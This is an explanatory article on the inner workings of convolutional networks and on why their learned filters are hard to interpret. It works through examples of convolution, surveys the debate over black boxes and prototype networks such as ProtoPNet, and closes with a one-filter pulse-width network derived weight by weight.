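# Why convolutional networks are called black boxes, and how their filters have been analysed

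## What happens inside a convolutional layer

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that takes in an image and gives an answer, such as the name of the object in the picture. The image passes through a long series of layers. Most of them slide small grids of numbers across the image, multiply those numbers by the image values beneath them, add up the products, and pass the results on as a new set of images. The numbers in the grids are set by a training procedure that uses labelled examples, not by hand.

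Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, trace the design of convolutional networks to Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron, a layered network loosely modelled on cells in the visual cortex, and to Yann LeCun's LeNet of 1998, which recognised handwriting. Such networks were not widely used until 2012, when researchers had both a very large collection of labelled photographs and enough computing power.

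Convolutional networks are called black boxes because anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every number in it, but those numbers do not explain why the network calls one photograph a husky and another a wolf. Hadji and Wildes complained that much work in the field relied on these networks with only a vague idea of why they succeed. They wrote that nobody could say exactly what training had put into the filters, or why some designs beat others.

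### One kernel on a patch of image

To a computer, a grey image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, large where the image is bright and small where it is dark. A kernel is a much smaller grid, most often 3×3, and its entries are weights. Here is a strip of image three pixels high and six wide, beside a kernel with −1 down its left column and 1 down its right:

```
 image strip              kernel

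 2  2  2  9  9  2        -1  0  1
 1  2  2  8  9  2        -1  0  1
 2  2  3  9  9  3        -1  0  1
```

The layer places the kernel over the leftmost 3×3 square, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, and adds the nine products. The middle column adds nothing because its weights are zero, so the result is the right column minus the left, (2 + 2 + 3) − (2 + 1 + 2) = 2. Moving the kernel one pixel to the right gives 26 − 6 = 20. Two more moves give 20 and −19.

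So the strip becomes 2, 20, 20, −19. The result is close to zero where the brightness hardly changes, large and positive where the strip brightens from left to right, and strongly negative where it darkens. On a whole image, the kernel also moves down row by row, and the results form a new image that marks vertical edges.

In deep learning, this sliding sum is called convolution. In signal processing, convolution first rotates the kernel by 180 degrees, and the version without the rotation is called cross-correlation. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, note that the distinction doesn't matter when the weights are learned, since training can just as well arrive at the rotated kernel.

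A convolution can also be written as a matrix. A 3×3 kernel on a 4×4 image turns 16 numbers into 4, so the matrix has 4 rows and 16 columns. An ordinary matrix of that size has 64 free entries, but this one has only nine, because every row holds the same nine weights in shifted positions, with zeros elsewhere. This restriction builds in two assumptions about images: that nearby pixels are related, and that a pattern worth detecting in one corner is worth detecting in another.

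### From kernels to a filter

A colour image consists of three grids, one each for red, green and blue. Each grid is called a channel, or feature map, and a layer deeper in the network may receive hundreds of them. A filter has one kernel for every input channel. Each kernel slides over its own channel, and the filter adds the results position by position to make a single output channel. A layer with 64 filters therefore produces 64 channels.

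The literature uses "kernel" and "filter" inconsistently. *Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on factory inspection, treats them as the same thing, whereas the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats a filter as spanning the full depth of its input. The second usage is safer because a "3×3 filter" on 64 input channels has 3×3×64 = 576 weights.

Suppose the strip above is one of two input channels, and the filter's other kernel gives 1, −6, 3 and 4 at the same four positions. The sums are 3, 14, 23 and −15. The filter then adds its bias, a single learned number that is the same at every position. With a bias of −5, the row becomes −2, 9, 18, −20. Finally, the ReLU, or rectification, keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, which gives 0, 9, 18, 0. The bias acts as a threshold here, so the weak response of 3 becomes zero along with the negative one.

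The whole layer fits in one formula:

$$y_o(i,j)=\max\left(0,\; b_o+\sum_{c=1}^{C_{\text{in}}}\sum_{u=1}^{k}\sum_{v=1}^{k} w_{o,c}(u,v)\,x_c(i+u-1,\;j+v-1)\right)$$

Here $x_c$ is input channel $c$, $w_{o,c}$ is the kernel that links it to output channel $o$, $b_o$ is the bias of that output channel, and $i$ and $j$ are the row and column. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) has the same expression with a general function σ in place of the maximum, since other nonlinearities are possible.

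A nonlinearity is necessary because everything inside the brackets is multiplication and addition, and a stack of such steps collapses into one step of the same kind. Without the ReLU, a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single linear step could not. Training speed was a major reason for choosing ReLU in particular. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton compared it with tanh, an older S-shaped function that flattens out at both ends. On a set of small photographs, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than one with tanh.

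### Stride, padding, pooling and the receptive field

The stride is how far the kernel moves at each step. A stride of 2 skips every other position, which roughly halves the width and height of the output.

Kernels run out of pixels at the border, which is why six columns of image gave only four results above. Over many layers the loss adds up. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) works out that ten layers of 5×5 kernels cut a 240×240 image to 200×200 and so slice off 30% of it. Padding, usually a frame of zeros around the input, prevents this. For an input of width $i$, a kernel of width $k$, a stride $s$ and $p$ pixels of padding on each side, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as

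$$o=\left\lfloor\frac{i+2p-k}{s}\right\rfloor+1$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The strip had no padding and a stride of 1, and 6 − 3 + 1 is indeed 4. One pixel of padding would have kept it at 6.

Pooling shrinks a channel by summarising small blocks of it. Max pooling, the most common kind, keeps the largest value in each block, which is often 2×2 pixels. If a strong response shifts by a pixel but stays inside its block, the pooled value does not change, so the network becomes a little less sensitive to exact position. VGG16, the sixteen-layer network from Simonyan and Zisserman's *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), pools five times, reducing a 224×224 image to 7×7.

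Each value in a channel depends on only part of the original image, called its receptive field. After one layer of 3×3 kernels, this field is 3×3 pixels. A value in the second layer depends on 3×3 values of the first, and through them on 5×5 pixels. With a stride of 1 and no pooling, $L$ layers of $k \times k$ kernels give a field $1+L(k-1)$ pixels wide. *Volatility Surface Reconstruction using Deep Learning under No-Arbitrage Constraints* (2026), a finance paper, uses this formula to get 11×11 for five layers of 3×3 kernels. Larger strides and pooling make the field grow faster. However, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the pixels with an appreciable effect fill only a fraction of the receptive field.

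The 3×3 kernel is popular because a stack of 3×3 layers can cover the same pixels as one layer with a larger kernel while using fewer weights. Three 3×3 layers cover the same 7×7 pixels as one 7×7 layer, but with $C$ channels throughout, they need $27C^2$ weights instead of $49C^2$. The stack also applies the ReLU three times instead of once. When Simonyan and Zisserman replaced each pair of 3×3 layers in a network with one 5×5 layer, the error rate was 7% higher.

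### Where the weights come from

Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs a batch of labelled images through the network and computes an error, which is larger when the network gives less probability to the correct labels. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error, which is called backpropagation. In gradient descent, the program repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Simonyan and Zisserman trained their networks for 370,000 steps, each using a batch of 256 images, and training one network took two to three weeks on four graphics processors.

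Nothing in this procedure favours a kernel that a person could read.

### Counting one layer

A standard layer has one kernel for each pair of input and output channels. Five of VGG16's layers have 512 input and 512 output channels, so each has 512 × 512 = 262,144 kernels. With nine weights per kernel, that is 2,359,296 weights per layer, plus 512 biases.

The network's first layer is much smaller. It maps three colour channels to 64 using 192 kernels, few enough to print on one page. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) counts 1,792 parameters in a layer of this shape, including biases. Looking at every kernel in a single 512-channel layer, at one per second, would take three days of continuous viewing.

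Even so, these numbers are small for what the layers do, because each layer uses the same weights at every position in the image. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each pair of input and output. The CIFAR-10 paper reports more than 1.57 million parameters for such a layer connecting a colour image of only 32×32 pixels to 512 outputs. A larger image would increase that number but not the number of parameters in a convolutional layer.

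A depthwise-separable layer has far fewer kernels than a standard layer. A standard layer filters across the image and mixes channels in a single sum, while a depthwise-separable layer does this in two steps. The depthwise step slides a single kernel over each channel and keeps the channels separate. The pointwise step, a convolution with 1×1 kernels, then forms weighted sums of the channels at each pixel without using neighbouring pixels.

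*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) gives the number of weights in a layer with $k \times k$ kernels and $C$ channels in and out as $k^2C^2$ for a standard layer and $k^2C+C^2$ for a separable one. With 3×3 kernels and 512 channels, the standard layer has 2,359,296 weights and the separable layer has 4,608 + 262,144 = 266,752. This reduction is close to the eight ninths that *SincDPNet* (2026), a paper on a compact network, derives as the limit for layers with many output channels.

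For anyone trying to understand the network, how the remaining weights are divided matters more than how many were removed. All the filtering across neighbouring pixels now happens in 512 kernels, one per channel, and the other 262,144 weights only set how much of each channel goes into each output.

### ImageNet and five networks

Most of the networks in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe it as having over 15 million images in roughly 22,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly contest that began in 2010 and drew entrants from more than fifty institutions. Its classification task used about 1,000 of the categories, with some 1.2 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. Some categories, such as the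 Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, are hard even for people to tell apart.

The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's highest-scoring label is correct. Top-5 error is a looser measure, the share of images for which the correct label is not among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

Five networks come up again and again:

- AlexNet, by Krizhevsky and colleagues, won the 2012 contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and its first kernels are unusually large, 11×11 with a stride of 4.
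- VGG16 has thirteen convolutional layers, all with 3×3 kernels, followed by three fully connected ones. Of its 138 million parameters, about 103 million sit in the first fully connected layer.
- InceptionV1, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions* under the name GoogLeNet, runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters side by side and joins their output channels. It is 22 layers deep, yet has a twelfth of AlexNet's parameters.
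- ResNet50 is a fifty-layer network with shortcuts, from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Each block of layers computes a correction $F(x)$ and adds it to its own input, so that the output is $F(x)+x$.
- ConvNeXt, which Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) built in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, is a ResNet remade with depthwise 7×7 kernels and with GELU, a smoothed relative of the ReLU. The best of the family reached 87.8% top-1 accuracy.

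The shortcuts in ResNet50 address a problem with training deeper networks. Kaiming He and colleagues found that, without shortcuts, a 34-layer network had a higher top-1 error (28.54%) than an 18-layer one (27.94%). The deeper network also did worse on its own training images, so overfitting was not the cause. Adding shortcuts reduced its top-1 error to 25.03%.

Accuracy figures from different years are hard to compare because training methods improved along with network designs. When Liu and colleagues retrained an unchanged ResNet50 with newer methods, its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8%. Some of their other changes had no effect on accuracy, such as replacing ReLU with GELU, which left it at 80.6%.

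### Where convolutional networks are in use

ConvNeXt was a response to the vision Transformer, a 2020 design that cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. Transformers soon overtook convolutional networks as the most accurate image classifiers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) places deep learning for vision, with convolutional networks at its centre, in the years 2012 to 2022, which suggests that this period is over.

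*Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls convolutional networks very common in computer vision and image processing. Applications published in 2026 include *Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing*, which uses one to monitor product quality, and *SincDPNet*, which uses a small one to recognise what someone is doing in a bathroom from a raw signal, for use in assisted living.

*Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (Spielman and Zwolak, 2026) describes laboratories that photograph clouds of ultracold atoms and must find solitons, solitary waves that show up as narrow dark dips, in thousands or tens of thousands of pictures. Convolutional networks do this far faster than people can. But Spielman and Zwolak worry that a network may reach high accuracy by memorising quirks of the imaging system that have nothing to do with solitons, and that its opaque decision rules make such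 a failure hard to catch. For this task, they avoided the problem with a simpler model that adds up separate contributions from a few physically meaningful measurements, and it did better than the convolutional network.

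## Why the learned filters are hard to read

### Secret, complicated or unexplained

Calling a program a black box can mean that its owner keeps its workings secret, that the workings are too complicated for anyone to follow, or that nobody can explain its answers in useful terms. These problems need different remedies. Publishing a network's weights ends the secrecy, but it doesn't make the workings easier to follow or the answers easier to explain.

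Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes secrecy from complexity. The example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Judging by the documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand the formula well enough if they could see it. A published deep network is open to inspection but too complicated to follow. Outsiders can still start analysing its parts because they know its inputs and the form of its calculation, whereas they may not even be able to test a secret model.

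It is less clear what would count as an explanation in useful terms. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers called models "interpretable" for various reasons, often without defining the term. Some meant post-hoc explanations, which describe an answer after the model has given it, such as a heat map over the image. Others meant transparency, where a person understands how the model works. Lipton divides transparency into three kinds, and VGG16 does badly on all of them.

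A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Each of VGG16's last three convolutional layers needs about 462 million multiplications per image, so a person doing one per second would need nearly fifteen years for a single layer. A model is decomposable if every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. VGG16's inputs are pixels, which have an intuitive meaning, but most of its weights have none. Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Training a linear model provably settles on a single solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks.

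Lipton argues that simpler kinds of model can also be hard to understand. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable either, and its weights can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy. Lipton adds that people have none of the three kinds of transparency.

Decomposability matters most when studying filters, because one might hope to say what a given filter is for, even though nobody expects to run VGG16 by hand.

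### From pixels to unnamed channels

Hadji and Wildes recount that, before deep learning, engineers designed the first stages of a recognition system by hand and trained only the classifier at the end. The engineers could therefore say what each stage was supposed to do. In a convolutional network, training sets the filters too, so no one has decided what each filter should do. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (Frija-Altarac and Toews, 2025) links the black-box criticism to the fact that very different networks can learn the same task without anyone designing the filters or knowing how the signal travels through the network.

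A filter's purpose is often clear from its weights in the first layer, but it is harder to see in deeper layers. The edge kernel from the worked example is easy to read because we know what a pixel value means. Suppose the same nine weights appeared in VGG16's tenth layer, in a kernel applied to channel 212. They would mark places where channel 212 increases from left to right, but we can't interpret that without knowing what channel 212 responds to. That channel is the output of a ninth-layer filter, which takes as input 512 channels from the eighth layer whose meaning is just as unclear. A single channel may also respond to several unrelated things.

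Even a kernel whose input channel is well understood supplies only one term of a sum. In the two-kernel filter worked through earlier, the edge kernel gave 20 at both the second and the third position, but the filter's outputs there differed, at 9 and 18, because the other kernel contributed −6 at the second position and 3 at the third. A person can keep track of two kernels, but a filter in VGG16's later layers adds up the outputs of 512, and the other 511 can cancel any one kernel's contribution.

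The ReLU also makes filters harder to read, because it makes the effect of a weight depend on the image. At the first position of the same example, the sum was −2 and the output zero, so a small change to any weight would not have changed the output. At the third position, the sum was 18, so the same change would have altered the value passed to the next layer.

### Different weights, same network

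A trained network's weights are also not the only ones that compute its function. Take the edge kernel again, as a filter on its own, with a bias of −5. Suppose that the next layer multiplies this filter's output by 4. Now double every weight in the filter, double its bias, and halve the weight that reads it:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right columns of the kernel | −1 and 1 | −2 and 2 |
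| Bias | −5 | −10 |
| Sums at the four positions | −3, 15, 15, −24 | −6, 30, 30, −48 |
| After the ReLU | 0, 15, 15, 0 | 0, 30, 30, 0 |
| Weight in the next layer | 4 | 2 |
| Contribution to the next layer | 0, 60, 60, 0 | 0, 60, 60, 0 |

The last row is the same in both columns, and it would be the same for any image. Doubling a number before the ReLU doubles the result, because a positive number stays positive and a negative one still becomes zero. For any positive factor $\alpha$,

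$$\frac{w}{\alpha}\,\max(0,\;\alpha a)=w\,\max(0,\;a)$$

where $a$ is the sum before the ReLU and $w$ is the weight that reads the result. Every filter in the layer can have its own $\alpha$, so there are infinitely many settings of the weights for one function.

The order of the channels in a layer is also arbitrary. If two filters swap places, and every filter in the next layer swaps the two kernels applied to their outputs, the network's output stays the same. A layer with 512 channels has 512! equivalent orders, a number with 1,167 digits.

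In some designs, filters can't be rescaled or reordered as freely without changing the network's output. Rescaling does not preserve the output exactly with GELU, the smoothed activation function in ConvNeXt, because doubling GELU's input does not exactly double its output. In a ResNet, shortcuts add each channel of one layer to the same-numbered channel of another, so all the layers that a shortcut joins have to be reordered in the same way.

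The size of a single weight therefore means little by itself. A weight of 4 in one network can have the same effect as a weight of 2 in another, and channel 212 in one network need not correspond to channel 212 in a copy trained separately. This is a weak argument that networks cannot be understood, since renaming every variable in a program doesn't make its logic any more mysterious. Multiplying a kernel by a positive number keeps the ratios between its nine weights, and reordering channels moves a kernel without altering it, so the shapes of kernels can be compared across layers and networks in a way that raw weights cannot.

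### Replies to the charge

A convolutional network can be hard to understand even though nothing in it is hidden. Anyone with the weights can compute every value in every channel for any image. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, agree that this is a complete description, but report that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to grasp how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Full access is still very useful in practice, because a researcher can feed in any image, remove any filter and repeat the experiment as often as needed, which nobody can do with a brain.

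A good prediction may also need no explanation. Lipton points out that if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. Lipton also warns that insisting on transparent models to win over doctors could hinder better health care.

Accuracy on test images may not measure what people care about. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated asthma patients as lower risk than others. Asthma patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care first would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Rudin describes a similar case in which a network trained on X-rays was responding to the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine and nothing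 medical. A test set from the same hospitals would not expose either fault, so accurate prediction is enough only when the test data resemble the cases the model will be used on.

For Lillicrap and Kording, understanding requires a compact description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. No similarly compact description is known for playing Go well. They expect image recognition to be more like Go, because a network that recognises objects has to store facts about a complicated world. Nobody could derive from a general principle that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns often hold them. In the experiments they cite, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 free parameters, and people could not make sense of the smaller versions either.

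A network's architecture, error measure and learning rule fit into fewer than 100 lines of code. Lillicrap and Kording think that this is the part to understand, and engineers reuse it when they build something new. But it does not explain why the network labelled one particular photograph a husky. Lipton's point about algorithmic transparency also applies, since a person can know every line of the training code and still be unable to show in advance that it will work on a new problem.

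*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) cites evidence that a network's weights might be described more briefly. In one study, as many as 95% of a model's weights could be predicted from the other 5%, and one training method reaches the same performance with a fraction of the weights. Many of the weights are therefore redundant, but 5% of a network the size of VGG16 is still almost seven million numbers.

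Lillicrap and Kording also consider whether a network might have a middle level of description, much as a physicist can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without listing the molecules. They doubt this works for brains, because the molecules of a gas are interchangeable while each brain cell may be unique, but they accept that a rough description can help predict particular things. Their argument concerns short descriptions that could perform the network's whole task. It does not rule out short, accurate statements about parts of the network, such as which shapes its kernels take, and they say that understanding a network trained on ImageNet may eventually be possible.

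### Networks built to be interpretable

Rudin argues that when a decision has serious consequences, people should build models that need no separate explanation instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. A second model that explains the first cannot match it everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the first. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong. Heat maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin prints two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

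Rudin rejects the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate. The best evidence against it comes from tabular data. On records from Broward County in Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin argues more generally that a dataset usually allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough to read. Rudin also suggests a legal rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

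Rudin acknowledges that images are harder. Deep networks have a large advantage on them, and a short rule about individual pixels would be useless. The proposed alternative is a prototype network, which compares parts of a new image with parts of images from its training set. Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues built one called ProtoPNet, described in *This Looks Like That* (2018), and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species.

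ProtoPNet begins with the convolutional layers of an ordinary network such as VGG16, which turn the photograph into a 7×7 grid with a list of numbers at each position. Each species has ten prototypes, which are lists of the same length. The network measures the distance between a prototype $p$ and the list $z$ at every position, and converts the smallest distance into a similarity score:

$$s(p)=\max_{z}\;\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

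Here $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. Each species' total is a weighted sum of the scores. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 against a prototype of its wing.

Training first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, so that each photograph has some part close to a prototype of its own species and no part close to a prototype of another species. It then replaces every prototype with the nearest patch from a real training photograph of that species, so each prototype can be shown as a picture. Finally, it tunes the weights of the sum.

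Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the ordinary networks on which they had built it, using photographs cropped to the bird:

| Underlying network | Ordinary version | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

The largest loss in accuracy is 3.5 percentage points, and both VGG versions became more accurate. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes to look through. On uncropped photographs, three networks that individually scored between 72.7% and 75.7% reached 80.8% when combined. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021), a later version whose prototypes can change shape, reached 87.8% on uncropped photographs.

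*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reports that ProtoPNet's published code let accuracy on the test images influence training, and that neither ProtoPNet nor the extensions it examined used a separate validation set. The published accuracies are therefore probably a little too high. Most of the results also come from narrow tasks, such as distinguishing kinds of birds or cars. *ProtoQuant* (2026) describes its method as one of the few prototype methods that can handle ImageNet, and it narrows the accuracy gap with ordinary networks but doesn't close it.

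### What a match means

The more serious criticism is that a ProtoPNet's explanations may not agree with what a person sees, because the network measures similarity between lists of numbers produced by convolutional layers. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, took photographs in which the network had correctly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. They then changed pixel values by at most 8 on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. The network still identified the species correctly, but it now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a high similarity score.

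Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment tested a problem that could arise without deliberate tampering, when training images come from different sources. They saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files. When they tested the network on uncompressed versions of photographs from those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the pictures looked much the same to a person. The network had learned to rely on traces of compression, and its explanations did not show this. Training on altered images made the network more robust but less accurate.

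*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people, in 19 online studies with 950 participants in all. Participants did not see the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations. They believed 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong answers when shown its explanations for them, the lowest figure of the four methods tested on birds. When they had to pick the correct answer from four, each with its explanation, they were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, compared with 25% for guessing. With heat maps from an ordinary network they were right 71.2% of the time, but this fell to 26.4% for photographs the network had got wrong.

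So the built-in explanations did not clearly beat the after-the-fact kind that Rudin wants to replace. However, the participants were not bird experts, and each study had only 50 of them. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity values and grouped the prototypes by species, so people did not see the process the network follows. It also argues that fine-grained ratings of vague ideas such as similarity are unreliable.

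Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on prototype networks and concluded that the networks are "not intrinsically interpretable in practice". When part of an image matches a prototype, the match does not show whether the colour, the shape or the texture was similar. Training the same network again can produce different prototypes. In one skin-lesion study they describe, a network learned a prototype for the coloured patches that appeared only in pictures of benign lesions. Unlike with an ordinary network, a doctor could at least see that prototype and object to it.

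Later work identifies further problems with prototypes. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), several prototypes often match the same part of the image, so what appear to be ten pieces of evidence may be only one. *Birds look like cars* (2025) shows that someone with full access to a trained network can make its prototypes uninformative. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) notes that training never ties prototypes to human concepts, so they may capture patterns that merely recur in the images.

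The main limitation of ProtoPNet's design for understanding filters is that its explanation starts after the last convolution. A version built on VGG16 keeps all thirteen convolutional layers and adds two more with 1×1 kernels, but the weights are no easier to read than those of an ordinary VGG16. Hoffmann and colleagues' noise works because it passes through these layers.

### The charge in 2025 and 2026

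Researchers still have no agreed definition of interpretability, the property black boxes lack. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls it "ill-defined", ten years after Lipton made the same complaint, and sorts models by Lipton's three kinds of transparency.

Spielman and Zwolak, the soliton researchers, use convolutional networks but object that heat maps give only a rough picture and do not show how each physical feature affects the decision. Their simpler model is an exact sum of learned curves, mostly one per measured feature, so a physicist can plot each curve and check it against theory. They make a similar case for using linear algebra to remove interference patterns from the same kind of image. Neural networks did only slightly better at this task, and the linear method's templates can often be traced to individual sources of scattered light.

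*Keeping Parts Honest*, a November 2026 paper on vision Transformers, argues that an exact sum is still not enough. Its model also splits each score into contributions from parts of the object, but any network with a linear last step could produce numbers that add up. The paper therefore tests whether a part's stated contribution predicts what happens when that part is removed from the image. It also replaces a part with the same part from another class. On the datasets of closely related classes, the model then predicted the replacement part's class in 57% to 80% of cases, and the contributions of the other parts hardly changed.

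Frija-Altarac and Toews respond to the criticism that convolutional networks are black boxes by studying their filters. They ask whether a few basic processes govern how information moves through the layers of any such network, whatever it was trained to recognise, and do not try to explain individual decisions.

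## A one-filter network explained weight by weight

Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (2023), in *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity*, tried to account for every number in one very small network, rather than look for processes common to all convolutional networks. They chose a well-understood task, in which the network estimates half the width of a pulse. The input is a row of 32 pixels, and the pulse is a centred block of one brightness on a background of another.

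The network has a single filter with five weights and a bias, followed by a ReLU. An output layer multiplies each of the 32 results by its own weight, then adds up the products and a final bias. That makes 39 parameters in all. Dagès and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 random pulses, slightly blurred and noisy, with brightness between 0 and 1 and a difference of at least about 0.2 between pulse and background. They trained one copy only on pulses brighter than their background, and another on a mix of bright and dark pulses.

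They looked at the trained weights but could not say what most of them meant. The filter looked like a derivative, a one-dimensional version of the edge kernel worked through earlier, but the bias and the output weights had no obvious meaning. The copy trained on mixed pulses also did badly, although the task looked trivial.

### Deriving the weights

To understand the weights, Dagès and colleagues designed the network by hand, asking at each stage which choices could still lead to the right answer. They narrowed the choices mainly by requiring that two pulses of the same width get the same estimate, however bright they are.

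This requirement determines the filter first. If all its weights have the same sign, the filter computes a kind of local average, and any nonzero ReLU output varies with the brightness of the image. A first-derivative filter gives zero wherever the brightness is constant, and for a bright pulse it gives an upward peak at the left edge and a downward peak at the right edge. Second and higher derivatives give upward and downward peaks at both edges, too close together for the output weights to treat them separately. Five weights can change sign at most four times, which leaves only a few cases to rule out. Dagès and colleagues do this with informal arguments and leave the "tedious formal proof" as an exercise.

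The height of both peaks still depends on the contrast, the difference in brightness between pulse and background. The filter's bias can remove this dependence for the downward peak. With a zero or negative bias, the ReLU removes the downward peak and leaves only the upward one, which varies with contrast. With a large positive bias, nothing is negative, so the ReLU has no effect. A small positive bias lifts the flat parts of the signal just above zero but leaves the bottom of the downward peak below zero. The ReLU then cuts that peak off at zero, leaving a dip as deep as the bias, whatever the contrast.

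The upward peak remains and still varies in height. Because the pulse is centred, this peak can be anywhere in the left half of the strip, so every output weight there must be zero. In the right half, only the position of the dip changes, and output weights that fall in a straight line turn that position into a number.

Written as a formula, on a strip running from 0 to 1, the estimate is

$$\hat r\approx b_a+b_h\int_0^1 a(x)\,dx+\alpha\,\frac{f-b}{2}\int_{P_l}a(x)\,dx-b_h\int_{P_r}a(x)\,dx$$

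where $a(x)$ is the output weight at position $x$, $b_h$ and $b_a$ are the biases of the filter and the output layer, $\alpha$ is the strength of the filter, and $f$ and $b$ are the brightness of the pulse and the background. $P_l$ and $P_r$ are the short stretches covered by the left and right peaks, each $2\Delta$ wide. Brightness appears only in the third term. That term must vanish wherever the left edge falls, which forces $a$ to be zero on the left half. Setting what remains equal to the true half-width $r$, and choosing the smallest weights that work, gives

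$$a\left(\tfrac12+r\right)=\frac{\tfrac14-r}{2\Delta\,b_h},\qquad b_a=\tfrac14$$

The final bias is therefore the average half-width in the data, and the output weights correct it up or down. (The paper's formula has an error in the ¼ term, so the version here follows from the equation before it.) The filter's bias must satisfy $0<b_h<\alpha\delta/2$, where $\delta$ is the smallest contrast allowed, because otherwise the faintest pulses would not reach zero.

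### One pulse at two contrasts

A strip of 12 pixels is enough to check the design. The kernel is −1, 0, 1, with a bias of 0.1. A pulse covers pixels 5 to 8, so its half-width is 2, and its brightness is 0.6 in one case and 1.0 in the other. The background has a brightness of 0.2 and continues past both ends of the strip.

| Pixels | 1–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–9 | 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast 0.4: filter | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
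| With bias | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| After the ReLU | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Contrast 0.8: filter | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| With bias | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| After the ReLU | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

After the ReLU, the two cases differ only at pixels 4 and 5. We can set the output weights to zero for pixels 1 to 6 and to 12.5, 7.5, 2.5, −2.5, −7.5 and −12.5 for pixels 7 to 12, with a final bias of 3. In both cases the weighted sum is then 0.1 × (12.5 − 2.5 − 7.5 − 12.5) = −1, which gives the correct estimate of 3 − 1 = 2. A pulse of half-width 4 moves the dip to pixels 10 and 11, so the sum becomes 0.1 × (12.5 + 7.5 + 2.5 − 12.5) = 1 and the estimate is 4.

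The weights learned for bright pulses closely resembled this design, with a derivative filter, a small positive bias, and output weights near zero on one side and sloping on the other. Dagès and colleagues compared the two by eye and acknowledge visible differences. They also trained networks on clean, unblurred strips of up to 256 pixels, which are closer to the continuous signal in the derivation, and found the same general pattern.

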